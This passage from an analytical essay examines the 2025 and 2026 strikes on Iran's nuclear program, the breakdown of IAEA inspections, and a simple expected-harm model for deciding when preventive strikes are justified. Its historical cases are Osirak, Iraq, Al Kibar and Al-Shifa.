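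At first the option seemed useful. In November 2023 and March 2024 the United States held off censuring Iran at the IAEA, partly because it feared that Iran would expand its nuclear program in response. In January 2024 the head of Iran's nuclear agency said on television that Iran had already achieved deterrence. In April, after Israel bombed an Iranian consulate in Syria and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, the general in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites explicitly warned that Iran might rethink its policy on nuclear weapons if Israel attacked the sites. Israel retaliated on a small scale, though it destroyed air defenses guarding one of them.

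Over the next six months Israel killed Hezbollah's leaders and destroyed most of its rockets. In October 2024 it destroyed Iran's best air-defense systems and much of its equipment for making missile fuel. Iran was now in greater danger of attack than in April, yet its officials mostly stopped threatening to build a bomb. Brewer infers that they had come to think the threats made an attack more likely. They tried diplomacy and quietly continued the weapons research, which Israeli and American spies could see.

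In his later work on deterrence without weapons, Fuhrmann gives three conditions for success. The state must be able to make bomb material, it must have a lot at stake, and its program must not be clearly meant for weapons. Brewer thinks Iran met all three and still failed to deter an attack, which is a problem for Fuhrmann's argument. He suggests that Israel doubted Iran would carry out its threat and expected to detect any rush to build a bomb. Iran's other defenses were too weak to make an attack look dangerous, and Trump, unlike Biden, was willing to let Israel go ahead.

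One could defend the theory by arguing that the secret research and the public threats had made Iran's purpose too plain. But the threat to build nuclear weapons if attacked was also weak, because a threshold state has none to retaliate with and can only promise to start building them, probably in plants that its enemy has just bombed. Iran also could not convince Israel that it would hold back if left alone, which is Fearon's commitment problem again.

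Brewer's evidence about Iranian thinking comes from public statements, press reports and conversations with foreign officials, so it cannot show what Khamenei himself believed. His suggestion that Israel trusted its spies to detect a dash for a bomb is also in some tension with the Post's report that Israeli analysts had lost that confidence. Perhaps officials disagreed, or Israel was confident that it could detect a dash at the time but not that it could do so for much longer.

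### The twelve days

Israel's first strikes hit Tehran at about 3:20 in the morning on 13 June. Ynet reported that Israel had already decided to attack and Washington knew it, so the talks between Iran and the United States planned for 15 June had become part of a deception. Israel bombed the plants at Natanz and Isfahan, destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers, and killed senior commanders and eleven nuclear scientists. Lillis and Cohen reported that Israel could not seriously damage Fordow without American bombs.

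The Trump administration sent Iran a last offer through Qatar on 15 June. The United States would lift all sanctions if Iran gave up enrichment at Fordow and any other working plant and stopped supporting groups such as Hezbollah. Iran refused. On the night of 21–22 June American bombers dropped twelve of the largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, most of them down two ventilation shafts, and two more on Natanz, according to Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026). More than two dozen cruise missiles hit Isfahan. The Pentagon's intelligence agency understood that Isfahan's lowest levels were too deep even for the bunker-busters.

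Iran fired more than 550 missiles and 1,000 drones at Israel, by Israel's count, killing 31 people and injuring 1,472. It also fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar before a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

Iran's government said 1,062 people had died in Iran, 276 of them civilians. The civilian figure may well be too low, because an Iranian organization had already counted at least 263 civilian deaths by 19 June, with five days of fighting left. Some civilians died in strikes aimed at individual scientists. The attack on the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi in a Tehran apartment block killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Israel missed another scientist, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, and killed his 17-year-old son. On the last day of the war, Israel killed Saber at a relative's house, along with fifteen civilians.

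### How long did the strikes delay a bomb?

Trump announced within hours that the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. Government agencies estimated that the strikes had set Iran's program back by anywhere from a few months to many years. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports several of these estimates, and Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* gives the later American one. For estimates marked "unpublished" in the table, the public has seen only the conclusion.

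| Date in 2025 | Source of the estimate | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June, before the American strikes | US officials speaking to CNN | A delay of months | Heavy damage at Natanz; Fordow almost untouched |
| Leaked 24 June | US Defense Intelligence Agency | "Maybe a few months" | Limited early information; low confidence |
| 25 June | Gabbard | Years to rebuild the three sites | New intelligence, unpublished |
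| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Years, and longer if Iran could not reach its nuclear material | Unpublished |
| 2 July | Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | One to two years, probably closer to two | Pentagon intelligence, unpublished |
| Summer | US intelligence | Up to a year for Iran to build a bomb | Unpublished |

Some of these people were answering different questions. Gabbard was talking about rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, but Iran would not need to rebuild them to make one bomb. CSIS considered two scenarios, both assuming that Iran had thousands of centrifuges in storage. If Iran still had its 60 percent uranium, it could install nine groups of advanced centrifuges in about six weeks and have enough weapons-grade material for a bomb five to ten days later. If it had lost its more highly enriched uranium, it would have to start from reactor-grade fuel and would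 need at least six to twelve months.

So where the uranium was mattered more than the state of the buildings. On the first day of the war, Iran's foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, and Grossi took this to mean Iran had moved them. Israeli officials thought the uranium was still at Isfahan and Fordow, under the rubble. In September, the IAEA said it could not determine the uranium's location.

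The Defense Intelligence Agency was probably wrong to think the centrifuges had largely survived. Grossi considered that "extremely unlikely", because the machines spin so fast that a sudden loss of power or a nearby explosion can wreck them. His inspectors could not get in to check, but they had been inside Fordow and part of Natanz days before the war began, so they knew what was there. The strikes also destroyed the plant at Isfahan where Iran could turn uranium gas into metal, a step it would need for a weapon.

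The later American estimate suggests that the delay was modest. If "up to a year" refers to the crude device that the CIA had thought Iran could build in six months, the attack delayed Iran by six months at most. It may have delayed a missile warhead by longer, though Iran would have found that harder to build anyway. None of these figures includes the time Iran would take to decide to build a weapon, or how the bombing affected its willingness to do so.

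### Was June 2025 the right moment?

Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, argued for acting in an interview with Frontline. He conceded that one could say Iran had never assembled a weapon, "but do you want to wait for that to happen?" A stronger argument is that Israel was losing warning time. Iran was adding a bomb's worth of near-weapons-grade uranium every month, and its scientists were shortening the work that remained. It also had an unknown number of centrifuges outside the inspected plants and was about to open another enrichment site. Each of these changes reduced the time between an order from Khamenei and a bomb, and Israel could not be sure of learning about the order.

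Waiting also risked letting Iran build up its conventional missiles. Israel said that Iran planned to have 10,000 within three years. If that is right, and each did as much harm on average as the 550 Iran fired in June, firing them all would kill about 560 people, and probably more once Israel ran short of interceptors. Hezbollah was badly weakened and Iran's air defenses were down, but both could recover if Israel waited.

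Much of this explains why Israel could attack at low risk in June 2025, but it doesn't show that Israel had to. A government that had wanted to bomb Iran for years would have found the same moment attractive even if the weapons research had not advanced. The war also showed that a state within a week or two of producing bomb material could still be attacked without disaster. For enrichment plants, the last chance to strike may therefore come later than Begin's reasoning about reactors suggests.

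Critics of the strike can argue that the threat of attack was already deterring Iran. Iran had been on the threshold for years, in the worst danger it had faced since the 1980s, and had still not built a bomb. Brewer thinks one reason is that its leaders doubted they could finish before Israel and the United States found out and intervened. By attacking, the two countries carried out the punishment before Iran had built the bomb they were trying to prevent. They also lost the inspectors, who had been at Fordow on 10 June and Natanz on 11 June, and left ten bombs' worth of uranium where nobody could check it. The talks might have failed, since Iran refused to give up enrichment, but the alternative to attacking in June was at least another meeting two days later.

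This argument is persuasive if American and Israeli spies would have noticed a decision within a few weeks and the CIA's estimate of six months was right. It is much weaker if Mossad's estimate of fifteen days was right. The public hasn't seen the evidence for either estimate, so outsiders should hold either view tentatively, but the burden of proof is on the governments that killed people based on their view.

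Some discoveries would greatly strengthen one side's case. If inspectors found undeclared enriched uranium, or investigators obtained minutes of the planned meeting with the missile commanders, Israel's most serious claims would look sound. A written order from Khamenei to resume the weapons program would nearly settle the matter in Israel's favor. A file showing that SPND had asked for permission to build a device in 2025 and that Khamenei had refused would support the Americans. Khamenei died in the second round of attacks in 2026, so he can no longer be questioned.

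American and Israeli files could also help, because they should show when the scientists began their new research and when each agency learned of it. If the gap was a few weeks, Israel would probably have had time to respond to an order to build a weapon. If it was most of a year, the Israeli analysts were right to doubt that they would get enough warning. But no file can show what Khamenei would have decided in 2026 if nobody had attacked Iran in 2025.

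## Do strikes end the danger? Iran from July 2025 to December 2026

The ceasefire of June 2025 lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killed Khamenei, and began a war that neither side has managed to end. Iran has kept inspectors out of every nuclear plant that the 2025 bombing damaged, and no inspector has seen its 60 percent enriched uranium since that bombing began.

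### How the inspections broke down

The IAEA pulled its inspectors out of Iran for their safety in June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Some cooperation resumed in the autumn. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. According to a report that the IAEA finished the day before the second war, Iran had by then let inspectors into twelve of the thirteen facilities that the bombing had spared. The thirteenth was a power station in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. But Iran did not let inspectors into the bombed plants or say what had happened to the uranium.

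Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had used a clause of the 2015 deal to bring back UN sanctions. From 28 September 2025, six old Security Council resolutions again required Iran to stop all enrichment. Iran regards their return as void. On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi 2025), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the situation. In February 2026 Iran wrote that continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied that a state can't make its safeguards obligations conditional on the end of threats. He is right about the obligation, but Iran's fear has some basis, since a report giving the uranium's location to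 IAEA members could also help an attacker target it. The attackers could have foreseen Iran's reaction, because Iraq had kept inspectors out for months after Iranian jets bombed the Osirak site in 1980.

### A second war and two failed truces

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi there to advise on verification. Technical talks were planned in Vienna for the week of 2 March, but the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. Israel had also attacked two days before a planned meeting in June 2025. The opening strikes in 2026 killed Khamenei and many senior commanders. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him.

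Pakistan mediated a two-week ceasefire on 8 April. The talks that followed failed, and the United States extended the truce indefinitely while blockading Iran's ports. In mid-June the United States and Iran reached an interim deal to end the war and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf that Iran had closed to shipping. ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026) noted that the two sides disagreed from the start about what the deal contained.

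The truce lasted about three weeks. After attacks on merchant ships near the strait, which Iran did not claim, American forces hit more than 80 targets in Iran on 7 July. The next day Trump said of the truce, "I think it's over" (Turse, *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles*, 2026). By August the United States was accusing Iran of breaking its promise to reopen the strait (The Irish Times, *No progress in talks aimed at reviving interim Iran-US deal*, 2026). In the autumn Qatari mediators spent several days on revised proposals without a breakthrough (Reuters, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue*, 2026).

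The talks were still stalled in early December. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes continuing strikes by both sides, though less intense than in the first weeks of the war. The United States maintained its blockade, and Iran claimed control of the strait. British maritime authorities recorded six incidents involving tankers between 4 and 6 December and classified five as attacks. An American F-16 crashed over the strait on 4 December, and the US military's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. Jeyaretnam (2026) reports in *Fighting With Iran Appears to Escalate Despite U.S. Claims of Calm* that the fighting may be heavier than the United States has admitted.

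### How far was it about nuclear weapons?

Trump gave many reasons for the war. In an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the nonproliferation researcher Castelli lists preventing an Iranian bomb, destroying Iran's missiles and missile factories, weakening its allied armed groups, sinking its navy, and overthrowing its government or at least its leaders. She notes that Grossi and the Pentagon later played down the nuclear justification.

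Only some of this is a preventive attack on a weapon that Iran might build. Iran already had the missiles and had used them in 2025, so prevention covers only the larger arsenal that Israel feared it would have later. Overthrowing the government is a different strategy, because it leaves the capability alone and tries to change who controls it. Castelli doubts the assumption behind this strategy, because a new government might also want Iran to control its own fuel production. The shah, under whom the nuclear program began, insisted on that control before the 1979 revolution overthrew him.

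The targets also suggest that the nuclear program was not the main concern. The strikes hit command posts, air defenses, airfields, and missile and drone sites, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On 2 March, two days into the war, Grossi told the IAEA board that he had no indication of a hit on any nuclear facility (IAEA, 2026). Later attacks damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and a heavy water plant. The fullest public damage list, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), mentions no attack in 2026 on the tunnels at Isfahan, where the agency thought much of the 60 percent uranium was. Perhaps the attackers knew that the lowest tunnels were too deep for their bombs.

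The timing is also odd, because the second attack came only eight months after the first strikes, which the Pentagon had estimated set Iran's nuclear program back one to two years. Either officials no longer believed that estimate, or they chose the date for reasons other than the nuclear timetable. Iran's government had killed thousands of protesters in January and may have looked unusually weak. The 2026 war was certainly preventive in part, but it is a poor example of a strike against latent nuclear capability.

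### Knowing less than before

In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still could not verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium. The agency was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 war, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran says the plant was attacked, but inspectors can't confirm this because they haven't located it.

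| | Early June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg by the IAEA's estimate, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and whereabouts unverified |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Running; inspectors visited days before the attack | Destroyed or badly damaged; no inspections |
| Enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June; first inspection due the next day | Exact location, condition and contents unknown |
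| Workshops that make centrifuges | No access since February 2021 | No access since February 2021 |

The bombing ended what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, although, as the last row shows, it did not cause all of the gaps in what they know. Each check of the material starts from the one before, so after a long gap inspectors have to measure everything again and compare the result with an old figure. Suppose Iran opened the tunnels tomorrow and inspectors found 400 kilograms of 60 percent uranium. The missing 41 kilograms, nearly enough for a bomb, might be under rubble or in a secret workshop.

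The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, to detect theft or diversion before anyone could use the material. By November 2026 it had not checked Iran's for seventeen months. If Iran's uranium and spare centrifuges survived, it has had about ten times the seven weeks or so that CSIS thought it would need to make the material for a bomb. If a false rumor spread that Iran was doing this, no independent observer could now contradict it, as an inspector at Fordow could have a year and a half ago.

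Iran may not be able to clear itself of suspicion even if it tells the truth. Iraq had destroyed its anthrax years before 2003 but could not prove it, and Iran could have the same trouble accounting for uranium lost in a collapsed tunnel.

Intelligence can fill part of the gap. The strikes on Khamenei and his commanders suggest that Israeli or American intelligence about Iran's leaders is very good, and analysts can watch the tunnels by satellite. The IAEA itself noticed regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan entrance in early 2026, but satellite images don't show what the vehicles are carrying. In the autumn, AP reports, the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about the program, so it evidently lacks information it wants.

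The second war ended most of the access that inspectors had regained. Since February 2026 they have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to visits. Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening its nuclear sites.

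### What the second war has cost

Iranian officials have given different counts of the dead. Anadolu Agency's *ABD ve İsrail’in İran’a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı* reports that Iran's judiciary put the number at 3,519 in June. State-owned Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026) reports that in November an Iranian official gave a total of nearly 7,200 for the two wars together, including 623 children. Subtracting the 1,062 deaths that Iran reported for 2025 leaves about 6,100 for 2026, about 2,600 more than the judiciary's June count.

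The renewed fighting doesn't obviously explain the increase. The Health Ministry counted 50 deaths in the first two weeks, according to Press TV's *Iran says 50 killed, more than 500 injured in recent US attacks* (2026). Rights groups' counts for the 2026 war differ just as widely, with HRANA reporting 3,684 deaths and Hengaw 7,650. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many of the dead were civilians.

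Lebanon's health ministry reports 4,386 deaths in the fighting there. Israel had lost 23 people by late April, and at least 13 American service members died in the first forty days. Even the American figure is uncertain, because the Pentagon took six months to count an army major who had died in March (Turse, 2026, *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death*).

The economic losses are still growing, so any total would be premature. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, and Trump's remark that the June truce was over pushed the oil price to its highest level in weeks. Attacks have also hit targets in neighboring countries, including data centers. On 17 May a drone damaged electrical equipment at a nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and the station had to rely on backup diesel generators. Grossi called this "a serious compromise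 of nuclear safety" in his June statement (IAEA, 2026).

The Iranian authorities have also intensified their repression in response to the war, according to Amnesty International, cited in Al-Monitor's *US-Israeli war created 'horrific' situation for Iranians* (2026). The repression predates the war, since the January killings came first, but the war has not ended it so far.

### Has the danger shrunk?

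Almost eighteen months after the first strikes, Iran has no known nuclear weapon and has lost most of its known enrichment plants. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that the 2025 strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). If Iran had kept producing 60 percent enriched uranium at its early 2025 rate, it would now have enough for about 27 bombs instead of ten.

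That is a real gain, although the first bomb would change far more than the twenty-seventh. Just before the second war, the IAEA and Western governments still believed that most of the 60 percent uranium was intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* also names the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz, as a place where Iran might rebuild.

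Critics argue that the 2025 strikes led to a second war, ended the most important inspections and gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb. The loss of inspections is beyond dispute. The link to the second war is weaker, because Trump also wanted to destroy Iran's missiles and bring down its government. But the first campaign left behind a stock of uranium that nobody could check, and the US demand that Iran give it up was one of the issues the February talks were meant to settle.

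Anyone defending the first strike therefore has to attribute to it at least part of the harm done by the later ones. The bargaining example based on Fearon's model assumed that each repeat would do the same harm, but the second round against Iran has done much more than the first. It has lasted nine months, with pauses, instead of twelve days, and it closed an oil route that had stayed open in 2025. Strikes on a program with hidden centrifuges and enough movable uranium for ten bombs will probably need repeating unless an agreement follows, whereas a raid on a single building, such as Al Kibar, may never need repeating.

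The claim about Iran's motives is the hardest to test. Some analysts conclude from the attacks that stopping short of a bomb left Iran exposed, and Iranian officials can conclude the same. Castelli objects that the program was never only a deterrent, since Iran's leaders also valued it as a mark of independence and status. That is a good reason not to assume they will now rush to build a weapon, and also a reason to doubt they will give the program up.

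Iran has had far longer than the six months the CIA thought it would need to build a crude device, or the fifteen days Mossad estimated. It may have lost the means to build one, decided against it, or hidden the work well. Only the first would vindicate the bombing, and public evidence doesn't yet show which explanation is right. A lack of evidence of secret work proves little, since the CIA missed Iraq's secret program after Osirak.

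It is too early to say whether the delay will last months or decades, or whether the blockade will win an agreement that the bombing did not. Much depends on Mojtaba Khamenei, and outsiders know even less about his intentions than they did about his father's. If inspectors reach the tunnels and find nearly all the uranium still there, Iran probably has not begun a dash for a bomb. If a large part is missing, they will have to find out whether Iran moved it before the first attack to protect it or afterwards to build a weapon.

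## What false alarms and missed threats cost

A government acts on a false alarm if it bombs Iran to stop a weapon Iran would never have built, and it misses a real threat if it holds back and Iran then tests a weapon. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, compare preventive war with the precautionary principle in environmental policy, which lets regulators restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful. They argue that in both fields, policies that reduce missed threats generally increase false alarms. They also note that the left tends to favor precaution against pollution and oppose it against rogue states, while the right does the reverse.

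How strong a warning must be before a government acts therefore depends on how bad a false alarm or a missed threat would be. Waxman (2009), in *The Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons*, similarly thinks that legal rules of evidence reflect choices about how to balance risks. He expects the intelligence in the hardest future crises to be open to reasonable debate that nobody can settle with much certainty.

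### A threshold for striking

A simple model can show how the two mistakes trade off. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Set the harm from a hostile state getting the weapon at 1, and measure everything else against that. Then:

- *p* is the chance that the program is real, meaning that it would produce a weapon if nobody stopped it.
- *e* is how much a strike reduces the harm if the program is real.
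- *b* is the added harm from provoking a state that would not have built a weapon.
- *c* is the cost of the strike itself, including the people it kills.

A strike is worthwhile only if *p* × *e* is greater than *c* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. Rearranging this gives the lowest chance at which a government should strike, *p*\* = (*c* + *b*) / (*e* + *b*).

| Attack | *c* | *e* | *b* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
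| Effective raid | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Weak raid | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Costly war | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100% |

The two raids do the same harm, but a modest change in the guesses about effectiveness and provocation doubles the threshold. Historians still dispute both for Osirak. In the case of the destructive war, no evidence would justify an attack, because the attack does as much harm as it prevents even when the program is real.

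The threshold also follows from the loss each error causes. Acting on a false alarm causes a loss of *c* + *b*. Missing a real threat causes a loss of *e* − *c*, the harm a strike would have prevented minus the loss from the strike itself. For the effective raid, these losses are 0.15 and 0.45. Missing a threat is three times as bad, so the government should strike once the chance that the threat is real reaches one in four.

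### What a one percent rule requires

A threshold of 1 percent makes sense only if missing a threat is 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. If the strike is certain to remove the danger and provokes nobody, its cost can be no more than 0.01. Provocation quickly makes a 1 percent threshold too low. If a strike halves the harm and *b* is just 0.01, the threshold is about 2 percent, even if the strike itself costs nothing.

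In Stern and Wiener's example, a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. A strike that was certain to remove that risk for one year would justify up to 5,000 deaths. Cheney's rule would justify up to 500,000, because it treats the 1 percent chance as a certainty. Stern and Wiener add that people may mind deaths in one huge disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths, so 5,000 expected deaths might weigh as much as 50,000 ordinary ones. That would justify a strike that caused more deaths, but a war can also be a huge disaster, and its deaths might then deserve the same extra weight.

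Critics have mocked this kind of arithmetic. Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) quotes the judge Richard Posner, who wanted governments to compare expected losses before going to war. His example was an adversary with a 50 percent chance of attacking later and doing 100 units of damage. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, repeats a parody that multiplies the tiny chance of an invasion from the moon by the harm of human extinction.

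The parody shows that anyone free to imagine an unlimited harm can justify any attack. It doesn't refute Posner, since a government still has to weigh the harms somehow. But if a government counts even the most remote catastrophes its enemy might cause, it should also count those its own attack might cause.

### Why warnings of rare threats are weak

Suppose 5 percent of suspected programs are real, and intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flag 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 suspected programs, 50 are real, and the agencies flag 45 of them. They also flag 95 of the 950 that are not real, so 45 of the 140 flagged programs are real, or 32 percent. If 1 percent of suspected programs are real, the agencies flag 9 real ones and 99 others, so 8 percent of flagged programs are real.

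A 32 percent chance would justify the effective raid but not the weak one. A second positive result from an equally good test would raise the chance to 81 percent, provided the two tests' errors are independent. In 2002 American analysts thought they had several separate signs that Iraq was rearming, but they had interpreted all of them on the assumption that Iraq was hiding something.

The record of American intelligence is better than this example suggests. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, checked almost 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found close to 80 percent of them correct. According to its online appendix, predictions that a state would seek the bomb were right 14 times out of 32 in 1957–58 and 43 times out of 51 in 1960–66.

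Nearly all of that improvement came from fewer false alarms. Analysts wrongly predicted an effort in 18 of the 25 assessments from the 1950s where none existed, but in only 8 of 100 such assessments from the 1960s. They caught a little over three-quarters of the real efforts in both periods. The analysts of the 1960s were roughly as accurate as the imaginary test, but their warnings were right far more often than the test's because 36 percent of the cases they assessed involved real efforts. If only 5 percent had, about a third of their warnings would have been right.

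Scholars disagree about whether nuclear threats are more often overestimated or underestimated. Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates of nuclear programs with what the programs were really doing, and wrote in Good Authority in 2018 that American and British agencies were right well over 90 percent of the time. He found that since the 1960s they had underestimated a program's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it, with Iraq in 2003 a major exception. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery sees Iraq as part of a decades-old habit of exaggerating nuclear threats.

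Both could be partly right, because agencies might expect too many countries to seek the bomb and still underestimate the few that make progress. Bollfrass's finding is the best evidence against assuming that most warnings are false alarms. He also found that estimates were more accurate where IAEA inspections were stricter. If he is right, an attack that drives inspectors out makes the next warning less reliable.

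### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 20 August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, killing one person and wounding eleven. The strike was partly retaliation for al-Qaeda's bombing of two American embassies in East Africa thirteen days earlier, but the United States chose this target because of a warning about what the plant could make. President Bill Clinton called it "a chemical weapons-related facility", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Strikes Afghanistan and Sudan, Claims Sudanese Target CW-Related* (1998).

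The main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA operative had collected near the plant. American officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, and one said they knew of no other use for it. The United States also cited intercepted communications, according to Human Rights Watch.

For the soil sample to indicate a threat, it had to contain EMPTA, the EMPTA had to come from the plant, the plant had to be making it for VX, and al-Qaeda had to be able to get the VX. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only 41 percent sure of all four.

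Critics attacked most of these steps. The treaty banning chemical weapons allows small-scale production of EMPTA for peaceful purposes, although nobody has documented a commercial product that contains it. Somebody might also have stored or transported EMPTA near the plant. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that the United States had released almost no details of its analysis. The chemist Thomas Tullius reported on samples from 13 places at the ruined plant, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole site. Laboratories found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), an outlet very hostile to American policy.

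Sudan asked the United Nations to investigate, but the United States opposed this and would not let an independent laboratory test its sample. In December Sudan circulated a study of the evidence by the researcher Michael Barletta, attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998). Barletta found no evidence that the plant had ever made chemical weapons. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Sudan Accedes to CWC* (1999), Sudan joined the chemical weapons treaty the following May. This was nine months after the attack, so the treaty's inspectors could not have checked the plant beforehand.

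Clinton's senior officials still defended the strike in 2004. William Cohen, the former secretary of defense, recalled intelligence leaders telling him that "it never gets better than this". They had some support from Jamal al-Fadl, an al-Qaeda defector who testified that the group had worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum. An article in the New York Review of Books calls his testimony partial but striking corroboration. But he dated the work to 1993 or 1994, before Al-Shifa opened in 1997. The United States may have been right about al-Qaeda's chemical weapons work but bombed the wrong building, in which case *p* was high but *e* was zero.

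The harm is also disputed. According to one press account, the plant supplied half of Sudan's medicines. Werner Daum, Germany's ambassador at the time, later said a "reasonable guess" was that the resulting shortages caused "several tens of thousands of deaths". He had no count to support this, so the figure deserves little weight. But even a hundredth of it would be several hundred deaths, compared with the one death the missiles caused directly. This problem often arises with plants that have both peaceful and military uses, because an attacker that is wrong about the weapon has destroyed something people needed.

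### What the model leaves out

A government can usually wait and learn more, but the formula compares only striking now with doing nothing. For the effective raid and a warning with a 32 percent chance of being right, striking at once has an expected gain of about 0.04. Waiting for a second independent test, and striking only if it agrees, has an expected gain of 0.12, because the test screens out nine in ten false alarms and keeps nine in ten real threats. Waiting remains better unless the delay reduces *e* from 0.5 to less than about 0.23, as waiting past Begin's deadline at Osirak would have done.

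In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that watches a rival's program and attacks only when a weapon seems imminent. The state can't see the program clearly, so sometimes the rival finishes a bomb first and sometimes the state starts a mistaken war. They also find that better monitoring may encourage a rival to start a program. One possible reason is that the rival expects a well-informed adversary to wait longer before attacking.

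The strike also has to be better than inspections or sanctions. Suppose inspections would provoke nobody and would cut the harm by 0.3 if the program is real, with drawbacks that amount to 0.02. The effective raid is then the better choice only if *p* is above 43 percent, compared with 25 percent when the alternative was to do nothing.

The threshold for attacking also depends on whose losses count. Posner wanted to compare costs and benefits "to the nation", which leaves out the people being bombed. In June 2025 about 34 people died in Iran for every one who died in Israel. If an attacker counts only a tenth of the harm its raid does, its threshold for the effective raid falls from 25 percent to under 18. A government owes more to its own citizens than to others, but that can't justify leaving foreign civilians out of the calculation.

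A strike also changes what other states do. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear program soon after the invasion of Iraq, and American officials credited the war. Stern and Wiener report the counterargument that Libya had been seeking a deal since the Clinton years, and that the war may have led Iran and North Korea to speed up their nuclear programs. They want an expert office in the White House to assess such side effects before an attack, much as an existing office there reviews the costs and benefits of environmental rules.

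Debs and Monteiro find that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that aren't arming. In the threshold formula, a more effective strike is worth launching on weaker evidence. A believable threat of attack also changes *p*, because it persuades many states not to arm, so a larger share of the remaining suspects are innocent.

Differences in cost have a similar effect. Debs and Monteiro argue in The Duck of Minerva that the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons program, largely because a war in Korea would have cost much more. A government that chooses its targets this way will attack where *c* is low even if *p* is higher somewhere else.

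### The four cases in the model

Comparing the cases requires an estimate of the harm a hostile weapon would do. For a bomb that would kill 500,000 people, the expected harm is 50,000 deaths if the state has a one-in-ten chance of using it, and 500,000 if it is certain to use it. The costs in the table are deaths divided by one of these two figures, except at Al Kibar, where the upper value allows for the war that Gates feared. The other ranges are rough judgments based on the disputes over each case. Each threshold has two values, one combining the estimates most favorable to a strike and the other combining the least favorable.

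| Case | *p* | *c* | *e* | *b* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | 20–70% | About 0 | 0.1–0.5 | 0.1–0.3 | 17–75% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30–80% before the war | 0.56–6.3 | 1 | 0 | 56% to never |
| Al Kibar, 2007 | 80–95% | 0–0.05 | 0.5–0.9 | 0–0.05 | 0–18% |
| Iran, 2025 | 10–70% | 0–0.26 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.1–0.3 | 20% to never |

Al Kibar is the only case in which a strike is better than doing nothing across the whole range. The table leaves out Rice's plan for inspections, so it doesn't show that the strike was better than that plan.

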